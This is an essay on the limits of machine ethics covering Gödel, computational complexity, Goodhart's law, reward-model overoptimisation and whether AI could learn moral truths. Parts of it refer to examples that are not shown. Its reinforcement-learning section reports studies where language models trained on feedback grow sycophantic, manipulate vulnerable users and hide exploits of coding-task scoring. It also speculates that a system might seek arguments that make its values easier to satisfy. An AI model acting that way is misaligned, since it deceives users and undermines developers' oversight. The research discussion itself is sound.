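Roger Penrose has argued that Gödel's theorem shows that people have an ability machines lack, because a mathematician can see that G is true although the system cannot prove it. If he is right, people might also recognise moral truths that no machine could reach. But the system can prove that *if* it is consistent, then G is true. The mathematician does better only if she knows that the system is consistent, and people have been wrong about the consistency of their systems. Gottlob Frege built his logic on an axiom much like the idea that every property determines a set, and learned from Russell in 1902 that his system was inconsistent.

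Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, which Barcsák (2025) discusses in *The Ethics of Logic*. He concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve.

Fox gives a reason to doubt the first option. Quantum mechanics appears to govern everything physical, a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps extremely slowly. If so, no physical process, including whatever happens in a brain, can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. This conclusion rests on current physics and is not a theorem, but someone who thinks Gödel's and Turing's results limit machines and not people has to explain why people are exempt.

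Machines also don't have to be consistent. The Indian Express' *Gödel and the logical limits of AI* suggests that Gödel's theorems may stop AI from being a perfect guide to decisions, since language models rely on probability and statistics, which are themselves formal systems. But a program that runs on mathematics can print false or contradictory sentences, as language models often do, so its outputs need not be the theorems of any consistent system. Turing observed in 1947 that these results limit only machines that never make mistakes. We still learn about ethics and mathematics from other people, who also make mistakes.

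None of this distinguishes ethics from mathematics. *What's So Shocking About Incompleteness?* quotes the logician Jouko Väänänen, who calls incompleteness "an unwelcome but unavoidable fact of life in mathematics". We still know that there are infinitely many primes. If ethics were incomplete in the same way, we could still know that it is wrong to burn babies for fun.

### Moral problems that would take too long

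Undecidability matters only when there are infinitely many cases. A charity choosing among 60 projects has finitely many options, so a program could in principle compare them all. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, asks how long such calculations take.

He introduces the problem with the example of a salad bar. A diner could take every ingredient she likes, which requires only one judgment per ingredient, but some of them may taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of the best salad, she has to consider every combination. With n ingredients there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 ingredients. The charity has the same problem if its projects affect one another, as when a vaccine is useless without refrigerators. A computer that assessed a billion combinations per second would need about 37 years for 60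 projects and about 40 trillion years for 100.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. They sort problems into classes:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which someone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
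- NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete.
- PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose the charity's projects don't affect one another, and the charity wants to know whether some set of them would save at least 500 lives within its budget. Anyone can check a proposed set by adding up the costs and the lives. But the general problem is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time.

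Stenseke looks for problems like this in the three main ethical theories and finds them in all three.

| Theory | What the agent has to work out | Sources of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Which plan has the best results | The number of possible plans; inferring causes from uncertain evidence; a changing world that the agent only partly observes |
| Deontology | Whether an act obeys the rules | The generality of the rules; other agents who respond strategically; the logic of the rules and the meaning of moral words |
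| Virtue ethics | How to become good through experience | The number of examples a learner may need |

Other computer scientists have measured some of these difficulties. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard in the networks researchers commonly use to represent causes and effects. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning in a partly observed world is as hard as anything in PSPACE, even when the plan's length is fixed. Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable when the plan's length has no limit.

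How hard it is to apply deontological rules depends on the language they are written in. If the rules use only "and", "or" and "not", a program can always work out whether they forbid an act, though it may take exponentially long. If they also use "all" and "some" freely, as first-order logic does, no algorithm can work this out for every set of rules. This comes closer to a moral limit than the button example does, since the agent may know all the ordinary facts. But a particular moral code may still be easy to apply, and mathematicians who reason in first-order logic face the same limit.

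A limit on learning from examples matters for virtue ethics. If cases can differ in 30 yes-or-no respects, there are over a billion kinds of case. If right and wrong followed no pattern, a learner would have to see every kind to judge them all correctly. People learn from far fewer examples, so either there is a pattern or they guess in most new cases.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is reasonable if a perfect machine must find the best answer to every problem that could arise under a moral theory, but perfect people are impossible for the same reasons. Complexity classes also describe how hard a problem is in the worst case. Programs routinely solve large examples of NP-complete problems, and the doctors with one ventilator have only two patients to compare.

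### What approximation changes

If finding the best option takes too long, an agent can look for one that is good enough. Suppose the charity has £10 million and three projects that don't affect one another:

| Project | Cost | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | £6 million | 70 |
| B | £5 million | 50 |
| C | £5 million | 50 |

A quick method is to start with the project that saves the most lives per pound. The charity then chooses A, can't afford anything else and saves 70 lives, whereas B and C together would have saved 100. There are better methods for this kind of problem that run in polynomial time and always find a choice that saves at least 99% as many lives as the best one. But if the projects can affect one another in arbitrary ways, no method can guarantee even coming close to the best choice without checking nearly every combination, since one it skips might be far better than all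 the rest.

Approximation suits some moral theories better than others. A consequentialist who saves 99 lives when she could have saved 100 has done nearly as much good as possible. Many consequentialists would still call her choice wrong, but they can say that their theory defines the right act and isn't a method for finding it. The rule "never kill an innocent person" is harder to approximate, because someone who follows it in 99% of cases kills innocent people in the rest. Stenseke sees advantages in combining such rules with consequentialism. An agent could, for instance, use a few simple rules to exclude most options and then compare the results of those that remain.

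Settling for a good enough option also makes moral choices easier to check. In 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of a given length. Finding such a proof may take an enormous search, but anyone can check it afterwards. Likewise, a charity that aims to save at least 500 lives can show that its plan meets the goal just by presenting its list of projects. If it aims instead to save as many lives as possible, it may find the best list and still have no quick way to show that no other list is better.

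## Goodhart's law and stand-ins for moral truth

The charity in the previous section's examples knew exactly how many lives each project would save. Real charities have only estimates. If a charity always funds the project with the highest estimate, that project will usually save fewer lives than estimated, because a project can reach the top of the list by being good or by having an estimate that is too high. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy (something measurable that people use in place of what they care about) tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises the proxy.

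Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Nobody can measure moral truth directly, if there is any, so people rely on stand-ins such as their own judgments, moral theories and the approval of others. Goodhart's law raises the question of whether these stand-ins remain reliable when someone optimizes hard for them.

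### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and its target. The moral examples here are not from the paper.

- Regressional: every score is partly noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for lucky noise. The project with the highest estimate will on average save fewer lives than the estimate.
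- Extremal: the proxy tracks the target in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones. People who feel more pleasure generally have better lives. But someone who spent her whole life on a drip of some euphoric drug would feel enormous pleasure, and many people think her life would be a bad one.
- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that leaves the target alone. People who feel little guilt have often done little wrong, but a pill that removes guilt doesn't improve anyone's conduct.
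- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the proxy. If investors judge a company's ethics by its code of conduct, an unscrupulous company can publish an excellent one.

The causal kind does not require any mistake about how the world works. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a regulator uses accurate wind measurements to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, someone who fully understands how guilt relates to wrongdoing can still break the connection by taking the pill.

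### Choosing the best of a thousand

The regressional kind is easy to calculate. Let V be the true value of an option and U its estimated value, with U = V + E, where E is the error. Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since V and E vary equally, each contributes half of U on average, so the expected value of V given U is U/2.

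Now suppose we pick the option with the highest score. The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.5, and the largest of 1,000 averages about 3.2. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so we multiply these averages by about 1.4 to get the winner's average score, then halve that to get its average true value.

| Number of options | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value of the best option |
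|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

With 1,000 options, the winner's true value is 2.3 below its score, compared with 1.1 below for 10 options. But its true value is also twice as high, so searching through more options is still worthwhile.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest kind of Goodhart's law to beat, since we can correct for it with Bayes' theorem. Here that means halving every estimate, which doesn't change their order. But the correction can change the order if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose project A scores 4, with an error standard deviation of 1, and project B scores 3, with an error standard deviation of only 0.5. A's expected value is 4/2 = 2 and B's is 3/(1 + 0.5²) = 2.4, so we should choose B.

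The problem is much worse if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's. In that case, the proxy and the target are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options, so those with higher scores tend to be worse.

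For example, let V be normal as before, but let E follow a standard Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with very thick tails. An option that scores 2 then has an expected value of about 0.7, one that scores 10 about 0.2, and one that scores 100 about 0.02. A true value of 100 is practically impossible, so a score of 100 is almost certainly due to a huge error. The highest score among 1,000 options will typically be in the hundreds, and the option with that score will be hardly better than one picked at random. We would do better to pick the highest scorer from only ten options.

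Charities could easily make errors of this kind. If someone confuses pounds with pence, a project will look a hundred times as cost-effective as it is. Philosophical arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical benefit carry a similar risk, because a small mistake about the probability can change the answer by a factor of a million.

### When a proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error, because it ignores part of what matters. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, and the value of a world is x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible world has about 3.3 of each and a value of about 6.6.

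Suppose beauty is hard to measure and we maximise happiness alone. We end up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If we started with 3 units of each, the value of the world has fallen from 6 to about 4.25.

Neth takes the general result from a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If producing each feature uses resources and the proxy always rises with the features it includes, then maximising the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. For example, if a proxy included happiness but not beauty and any beauty were left, we could give up a little of it and use the resources to produce more happiness, so happiness would not yet be at its maximum.

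Maximising the proxy doesn't always make things worse. If we had started with 2 units of each, the world's value would have risen from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore adds a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when our world has more than the minimum of some feature that the proxy leaves out, and any world with only the minimum of that feature would be worse than ours. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must eventually do more harm than leaving things alone.

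Neth thinks the condition is plausible whenever we can't measure everything that matters. But it is a claim about value, and people can dispute it. Someone who thinks fairness matters in itself will expect a policy that maximises total welfare to sacrifice fairness whenever the two conflict. A utilitarian will answer that fairness matters only when it affects welfare, so the policy leaves out nothing that matters.

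### Moral theories as proxies

In reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles to fit their judgments about particular cases, most of them fairly ordinary. We can therefore think of a moral theory as a proxy for whatever those judgments were tracking, and ask whether it is still a good proxy in cases very different from the ones it was fitted to.

Two versions of utilitarianism show how badly a stand-in can fail. On one version, the best world has the highest total welfare, and on the other it has the highest average. The two always rank worlds the same way if the number of people stays the same, because the average is then the total divided by a fixed number. Someone who considered a million such cases would find no evidence for either version over the other. But in Huemer's comparison of 100 very happy people with 10,100 people whose lives are barely worth living, the second world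 has about three times the total welfare of the first and 3% of its average. Better measurement would not have revealed this difference in cases where the population stayed the same.

The blogger Scott Alexander generalises the point in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), starting with happiness. Scandinavians rate their lives most highly on a scale from 0 to 10, but Latin Americans report the most positive emotion. Children learn the word "happy" from clear cases of happiness and unhappiness, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't determine whether happiness means positive emotion or a high rating of one's life. So two people who learned the word in the same way may disagree about whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans, even though they agree about nearly everyone else.

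Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But with the power to rearrange the universe, a utilitarian might fill it with rats on heroin, while a believer might have everyone sing hymns forever. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland. A passenger traveling between those stations can take any of them, but after West Oakland one train goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map.

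Alexander admits that this is more than the familiar statistical pattern in which the top scorer on one test is rarely the top scorer on another. The person with the strongest arms still has a good grip, but the utilitarian's ideal universe would be an abomination to the believer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that happiness is a poor example, because people pursuing a meaningful goal through adversity give up positive emotion at every level, not just at the extremes. If that is right, Alexander needs another example to introduce the idea, but his argument about moral theories can stand without the happiness example.

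He exaggerates how much people agree about ordinary life. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether it is wrong to eat meat. Still, the disagreement about population shows that theories can agree on a huge range of cases and give opposite answers in others.

The proxy may also be our intuitions rather than the theory. Huemer distrusts our intuitions about large populations, so for him they are the unreliable stand-in, and we should trust the theory when the two conflict. Goodhart's law gives us reason to expect one of them to fail at the extremes, but we can't tell from the law which one.

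### How mathematicians dealt with the size of infinite sets

Mathematicians have had a similar experience with the word "size". There are two natural ways to compare the sizes of two collections. One is to match their members. If every guest has their own chair and no chair is empty, there are as many chairs as guests. The other is to check whether one collection is part of the other, since a whole is larger than its part. For finite collections, these tests never conflict.

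The two tests give different answers for infinite collections. We can match each natural number n with the even number 2n, with none of either kind left over, so by the matching test there are as many even numbers as natural numbers. But the even numbers are only part of the natural numbers, so by the part-whole test there are fewer of them.

In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor chose matching as his definition of size for infinite sets, which mathematicians now call cardinality. One advantage of matching is that it can compare sets with no members in common, such as the even numbers and the odd numbers, while the part-whole test can't. Usefulness was part of the reason for this choice, as it was for adopting the Axiom of Replacement.

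Mathematicians could settle the matter by definition because they didn't have to give anything up. They can still say that the even numbers are a proper part of the natural numbers and make up about half of the numbers up to any large limit. Both statements are true, and neither contradicts the claim that the two sets have the same cardinality. Someone who prefers the part-whole idea can build a different theory of size on it, as Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso have done.

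A definition would not settle a moral question in the same way. Suppose there were infinitely many sick people, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. One plan would cure everyone, and another would cure only the people with even numbers. If we compare sizes by matching, both plans cure the same number of people. But nobody would conclude that the choice doesn't matter, since the first plan cures everyone the second does and infinitely many others. The mathematics is the same as before, but here we have to decide which way of comparing the plans matters morally, and a definition of "size" wouldn't settle that.

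### Proof checking and approval as training signals

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and training optimises it very strongly.

A proof checker can score a system that proves theorems. A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, so if it rejects 999,999 attempts and accepts one, that one is valid. By contrast, if a system produces a million moral arguments and only one convinces a judge, it may just be the one whose mistake is hardest to spot.

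Even so, passing a proof checker is only a proxy for what a mathematician wants, because the formal statement may not match what she meant. Suppose she wants to know whether there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³. There are none, but if she forgets to write "positive", the system can answer yes, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. That proof is valid, so the checker accepts it, and the system is rewarded without solving the problem she had in mind. The harder a system searches, the more likely it is to find such a loophole if there is one. But the flaw is in a single short statement, and if she reads and corrects it before the search begins, no attempt can exploit it.

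When a moral argument is scored by a judge's approval, there is no single statement to correct. She may approve because the argument is sound, or because it is long, confident or flattering, and each new argument is another chance to mislead her.

Developers often add another proxy by training a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model as a "gold" standard in place of human judges and trained others to imitate it. When the researchers optimised answers for an imitation's score, the gold score rose at first but eventually fell as optimisation continued.

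The paper gives length as an example. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The researchers thought the models they tested were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, but warned that later ones might. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues also found, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point worsens performance on the true objective.

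Neth connects this problem with more recent findings that language models become sycophantic and deceptive when developers train them on users' feedback. Williams and colleagues (2025), whom Neth cites, found that even if only 2% of simulated users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. Average approval would be a poor way to detect such manipulation. Neth also cites evidence that models exploit flaws in the scoring of coding problems and hide that they are doing so.

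One remedy Neth considers is to stop optimising when things start to get worse, which requires someone to notice the decline. The researchers with a gold standard could see it on a graph. In ethics, we can only check a judge's approval against further moral judgments, which may have the same weaknesses.

Using an expert as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts. For each case, the ethicist rated how strongly each of four duties applied, including respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and then chose the response she thought was right. The program searched for a rule that would reproduce all her choices. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed one verdict for each case. Even if it had worked perfectly, it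 would have predicted only what that ethicist would advise, and other ethicists might have thought her wrong.

Developers can detect some moral errors without knowing the right answer, however. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change language models' moral choices. PsyPost describes another 2025 study, in which models tended to answer "no" to moral questions, even when this meant giving conflicting verdicts on logically identical cases. Developers could reward models for giving the same verdict however someone words the question. This would be a useful check, but it wouldn't ensure that the verdicts were right, because a model that approved of every act would get a perfect score.

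### Studies of how people rate AI moral reasoning

Several studies have asked people to compare moral reasoning by AI systems and by humans. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model now long out of date, to explain why the act in each of ten short scenarios was or was not wrong. The scenarios included an armed robbery and a man wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers also asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course and selected the best of their answers.

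The researchers then showed the ten pairs of answers to American adults, without revealing that a computer had written any of them, and analysed the responses of 286. Participants compared the answers on ten qualities. They had a modest but very consistent preference for the computer's answers in overall quality, with a median score of −1.4 on a scale from −10 (always preferring the computer's answer) to +10 (always preferring the human's). They judged the computer's answers more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, but not significantly more compassionate.

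When the participants later learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them identified the computer's answer more than half the time. About 70% mentioned differences in word choice, and as many mentioned length. The computer's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the preference to style.

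Undergraduates are also a fairly easy comparison. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared a later model, GPT-4o, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, which reported on an early version of the study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American, thinks we should treat such results with caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

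In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to reduce the influence of style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model. They showed 20 dilemmas from the column to laypeople, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy. When participants had to choose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's without knowing the source, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them took part in this comparison, so that result could easily be chance.

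In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues tested how much the source of advice affects people's preferences. Of those who had not yet seen any advice, 72.6% preferred to get it from a human expert. Among those who read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred the human's, and among those who read the same texts without labels, 46.3% did. The labels therefore raised the preference for the human's advice by about seven percentage points without changing the advice itself.

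All these studies measure approval. The AI's advice may have been better, but the experiments could not show this because the researchers had no independent way to find out which advice was right. By contrast, if people preferred an AI's proof to a mathematician's, we could check both proofs in Lean. OpenAI also trained these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so we would expect favourable ratings whether or not training improved the models' moral reasoning. One of the researchers behind the study of "no" answers told PsyPost that models are good at giving answers that "superficially appear compelling".

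### Whether Goodhart's law needs a true target

An antirealist may object that this discussion assumes there is a moral truth for the proxies to miss. In the formula U = V + E, the error E is the difference between an option's score U and its true value V, so E is undefined if options have no true value.

But a target doesn't have to be a fact independent of us. Someone who runs a charity may believe that moral claims only express attitudes, and still want to save lives. If she relies on inflated estimates, she will save fewer lives than she could have, which is a failure by her own standards. Neth shows that the case against maximising a proxy can be made from weak assumptions. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of outcomes from better to worse, not exact quantities of value, and the ordering can have gaps. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that some outcome is best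 and that every best outcome includes more than the minimum of something the proxy ignores. This is enough to show that maximising the proxy never leads to a best outcome, though it may still improve on the present.

The objection is harder to answer if people don't have a settled ordering even by their own standards. *Goodhart*, an essay on how AI systems could learn human values, recommends learning values without assuming that there are "True Values" to find. Any procedure for working out what people value has to model them, and different reasonable models may give different results. Alexander describes the same difficulty in himself. His morality amounts to following all the train lines at once, so once they separate, every destination seems awful to him. If nothing about him determines which destination he would prefer, no theory can be wrong about which one he prefers.

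This limits what an antirealist can learn from Goodhart's law about the strangest cases, such as how to redesign the universe. It matters less when every plausible account of what people value leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a judge approves of an argument for selling a drug because it conceals how many patients the drug kills. She has been misled whether she cares about total welfare, average welfare or keeping promises, and whether or not there are moral facts.

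Alexander thinks the conflict between moral theories in extreme cases is a problem only for subjectivists like himself, who believe that morality depends on what we mean by it. He tells those who think morality is part of the natural world to "just do the thing that's actually ethical". But they have to find out what that is, and they rely on judgments formed in ordinary life just as he does. If total and average utilitarianism fit all those judgments equally well, a realist could believe that at most one of them is true without knowing which, if either, it is.

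## Whether AI systems could learn moral truths

If total and average utilitarianism fit all our ordinary moral judgments equally well, perhaps a better reasoner than any human could work out which is true, if either is. Whether an AI system could do this involves three separate questions: could it form true moral beliefs, could anyone tell that it had, and would it act on them? A system might hold the correct view of population ethics, but nobody might be able to distinguish it from a system with a persuasive but false view. Either system might also ignore its view when it acts. "Belief" here means only that a system treats a claim as true in its reasoning, whether or not the system is conscious.

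Whether a system could have true moral beliefs depends on what moral truths are, if there are any.

### If moral truths are like theorems

A correct proof establishes the same theorem whether a human, an AI or an extraterrestrial produces it. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) infers from this that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems will agree about morality. She doesn't claim certainty, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them would still be open questions.

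People who prove the same theorem have started from the same axioms. If we gave one AI system ZFC and another ZF plus the negation of the Axiom of Choice, they would disagree about whether every vector space has a basis, however intelligent they were. They would agree only about what follows from each set of axioms. Similarly, two systems could both follow Huemer's proof about happy and drab worlds, but one could accept the Repugnant Conclusion while the other rejected the premise of benign addition.

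To converge on moral truth, good reasoners need not only intelligence but also either starting judgments that are already close to the truth or a way of revising bad ones that leads towards it. Intelligence helps them find contradictions and unnoticed consequences, which may rule out many moral views. But a moral code can be coherent and still be wrong, as Berry pointed out, and a clever system with a coherent but terrible code might never find a reason to change it.

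A realist could reply that people can recognise moral reasons and that AI systems could learn to do so from us. This is plausible for obvious claims, but a system that learns from our judgments may also learn our mistakes. Zgliczyński-Cuber (2025), in *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis*, hopes that a suitable system could overcome these mistakes by finding moral patterns across many cultures that people have missed. He suggests distinguishing such patterns from statistical accidents by checking that they carry over from one area of ethics to another, survive counterexamples, predict how moral views will develop and are as simple as possible.

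The proposal is speculative, and its criteria are too weak. Favouring one's own group is a simple pattern found in many cultures, and it helps to predict people's moral judgments, but that hardly shows it is right. Predicting what people will come to believe is also different from finding out what is true.

Sekatskaya describes another route to agreement, which requires no independent moral facts. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because they face similar problems in the water. Any beings who have to cooperate might likewise adopt similar norms, such as a rule against killing members of their own group. Such convergence could give AI systems some of our values, but only while they need to cooperate with us. It also wouldn't settle questions like the one about total and average welfare, which make little difference to whether a group survives.

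### If many moralities are true

If moral pluralism is true, learning moral truths is fairly easy. In Nora's case, a system could know both that donating her money is right₁, because it does more good, and that repaying her friend is right₂, because it keeps her promise. It could learn a hundred other moralities in the same way, without error. But it would still have to decide what to advise Nora, or what to do with money of its own.

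In practice, an AI system's developers would largely decide which moral views it learns. Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, points out that training on human feedback produces a system that people can teach to hold any moral view they like. He contrasts a scale, which weighs things, with a machine that can acquire an arbitrary opinion about how heavy they are. This should worry a traditional realist, who thinks most of those views are false. A pluralist can say that many of them are true of their own subject matter, but then the important choice is which morality to teach, and learning more moral truths would not settle that choice.

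### If moral truth is the outcome of an ideal procedure

Constructivist philosophers think that moral truths are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's actual attitudes. The procedure might be to give people all the relevant facts and let them reflect until their views settle.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a goal of this kind for AI, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act on the wishes that agreed. He did not offer this as a definition of moral truth, but a constructivist could use something similar as one. The AI would then have to answer an extremely hard factual question, what people would think in certain circumstances, but it would need no special insight into morality.

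Dai worried that someone who met the same moral arguments in a different order might reach different conclusions. Idealised people might too, because giving them more facts and more time does not guarantee that they will all agree.

Combining the views of several people can cause the same trouble, even if each person's view is perfectly settled. Suppose that three idealised people have considered how a hospital should allocate its one ventilator:

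| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia | Patient most likely to survive | Younger patient | Coin toss |
| Yusuf | Younger patient | Coin toss | Patient most likely to survive |
| Zoe | Coin toss | Patient most likely to survive | Younger patient |

Two of the three prefer the patient most likely to survive over the younger patient, two prefer the younger patient over a coin toss, and two prefer a coin toss over the patient most likely to survive. If an AI compares two options by majority vote and then compares the winner with the third, the third option will win, whichever one it is.

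Yudkowsky's proposal partly avoids this problem, because the AI acts only on wishes that idealised people share. In this case it would leave the decision to the hospital. But if idealised people disagreed about as much as moral philosophers do, the AI would have little to act on. We could specify the procedure in more detail, for instance by fixing the order of the arguments or the rule for combining views. Different details would favour different moral conclusions, though, and we would need a reason to choose among them.

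### Fair principles instead of true ones

There may be no moral truths, or none that anyone can show to be true. Developers still have to decide how their systems should behave. One proposal is to look for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory.

The case for this does not depend on antirealism. Suppose a developer discovered the true morality. As Rawls argued, reasonable people can consider the same evidence carefully and still disagree about how to live, so she probably could not convince everyone. If she built it into a powerful AI system, she would impose it on people with good reasons to doubt it.

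One way to look for fair principles is to start with what people already agree on. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights promote welfare, but they can agree that nobody should be tortured. But the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid things, and give an AI system little guidance about what to aim for. Rights to health care or education would give it more, but fewer people support them. People can also agree on a principle without agreeing on what it means. Jobin and colleagues (2019) examined 84 documents on AI ethics and found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what the principles meant.

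Another way is to use Rawls's veil of ignorance and ask which principles people would choose for AI if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or their position in society. They would probably want AI systems to be safe, and they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose.

A critic can object that fairness is a moral idea too. Someone who is certain of God's will may see no reason to compromise with people who disagree. An antirealist can answer that she simply wants AI systems to treat people fairly and isn't reporting an independent fact. A realist would have to say that fairness really matters, and that we can be surer of this than of any complete moral theory. Looking for fair principles therefore reduces how much moral knowledge developers need, but a realist will still think they need some.

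### What evolutionary debunking means for AI

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that people who want to give AI systems the right values can't avoid evolutionary debunking arguments like Street's. According to the most ambitious version, evolution shaped our values without tracking moral truth, so they are deeply mistaken in ways we can't correct. If that is correct, we can't make a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI.

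Dale and Saad argue that we can't avoid the problem by telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because our choice of this goal rests on a moral judgment that the argument also debunks. Constructivists aren't completely safe from the argument either. They have to say that a moral belief, such as the belief that wasting food is always wrong, is false if ideal reflection on its evolutionary origins would lead people to abandon it. Even our idea of a fair procedure may have evolved because it helped our ancestors cooperate.

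The ambitious argument is hard to accept because we would have to give up so many beliefs at once. More limited arguments are more plausible. For instance, people may care less about animals because evolution made them favour their own group. An AI system that couldn't respond to arguments like this would keep our prejudices. But a system that responded too readily might conclude that friends and family don't matter, since our concern for them also has tribal origins. It could even look for debunking arguments that would give it values it found easier to satisfy.

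A capable system could also apply the argument to its own values. It would know that humans had chosen its initial values, and that humans often try to influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. Someone could explain why it approves of honesty by describing its training, without mentioning whether honesty is good. Street raises the same kind of challenge for human values.

Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding well won't make a dangerous system safe. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only when its members largely agree. In their example, the members are a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would give them made-up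 evidence against the belief that premature death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would do nothing if even one member voted no.

This could prevent some disasters, but only if the members make different mistakes. Dale and Saad's simplest version uses three copies of GPT-4, each fine-tuned to take on a different outlook. All three would still share any errors that fine-tuning didn't remove.

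### Who writes the answer key

If an AI system writes out a formal proof, people can check it in Lean without trusting the system. Researchers who test moral reasoning have no comparable check. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models, and 52 of them compared the models' judgments with some reference standard. These standards were human opinions, ranging from the verdicts of online crowd workers to those of experts.

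A model can get a high score on such a test by predicting what people will say. If the people are right, the model will be right too, but the score can't show whether they are. A model that had found a moral truth most people reject would lose marks for it.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that nearly all the tests describe cases in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. A test might ask whether a doctor should lie to a dying patient, whereas a real assistant might first have to notice, among hundreds of emails about appointments, that someone is misleading a patient. Only three of the papers tested whether models can tell when they need more information. None investigated whether the reasons a model gives for a verdict are what actually led to it.

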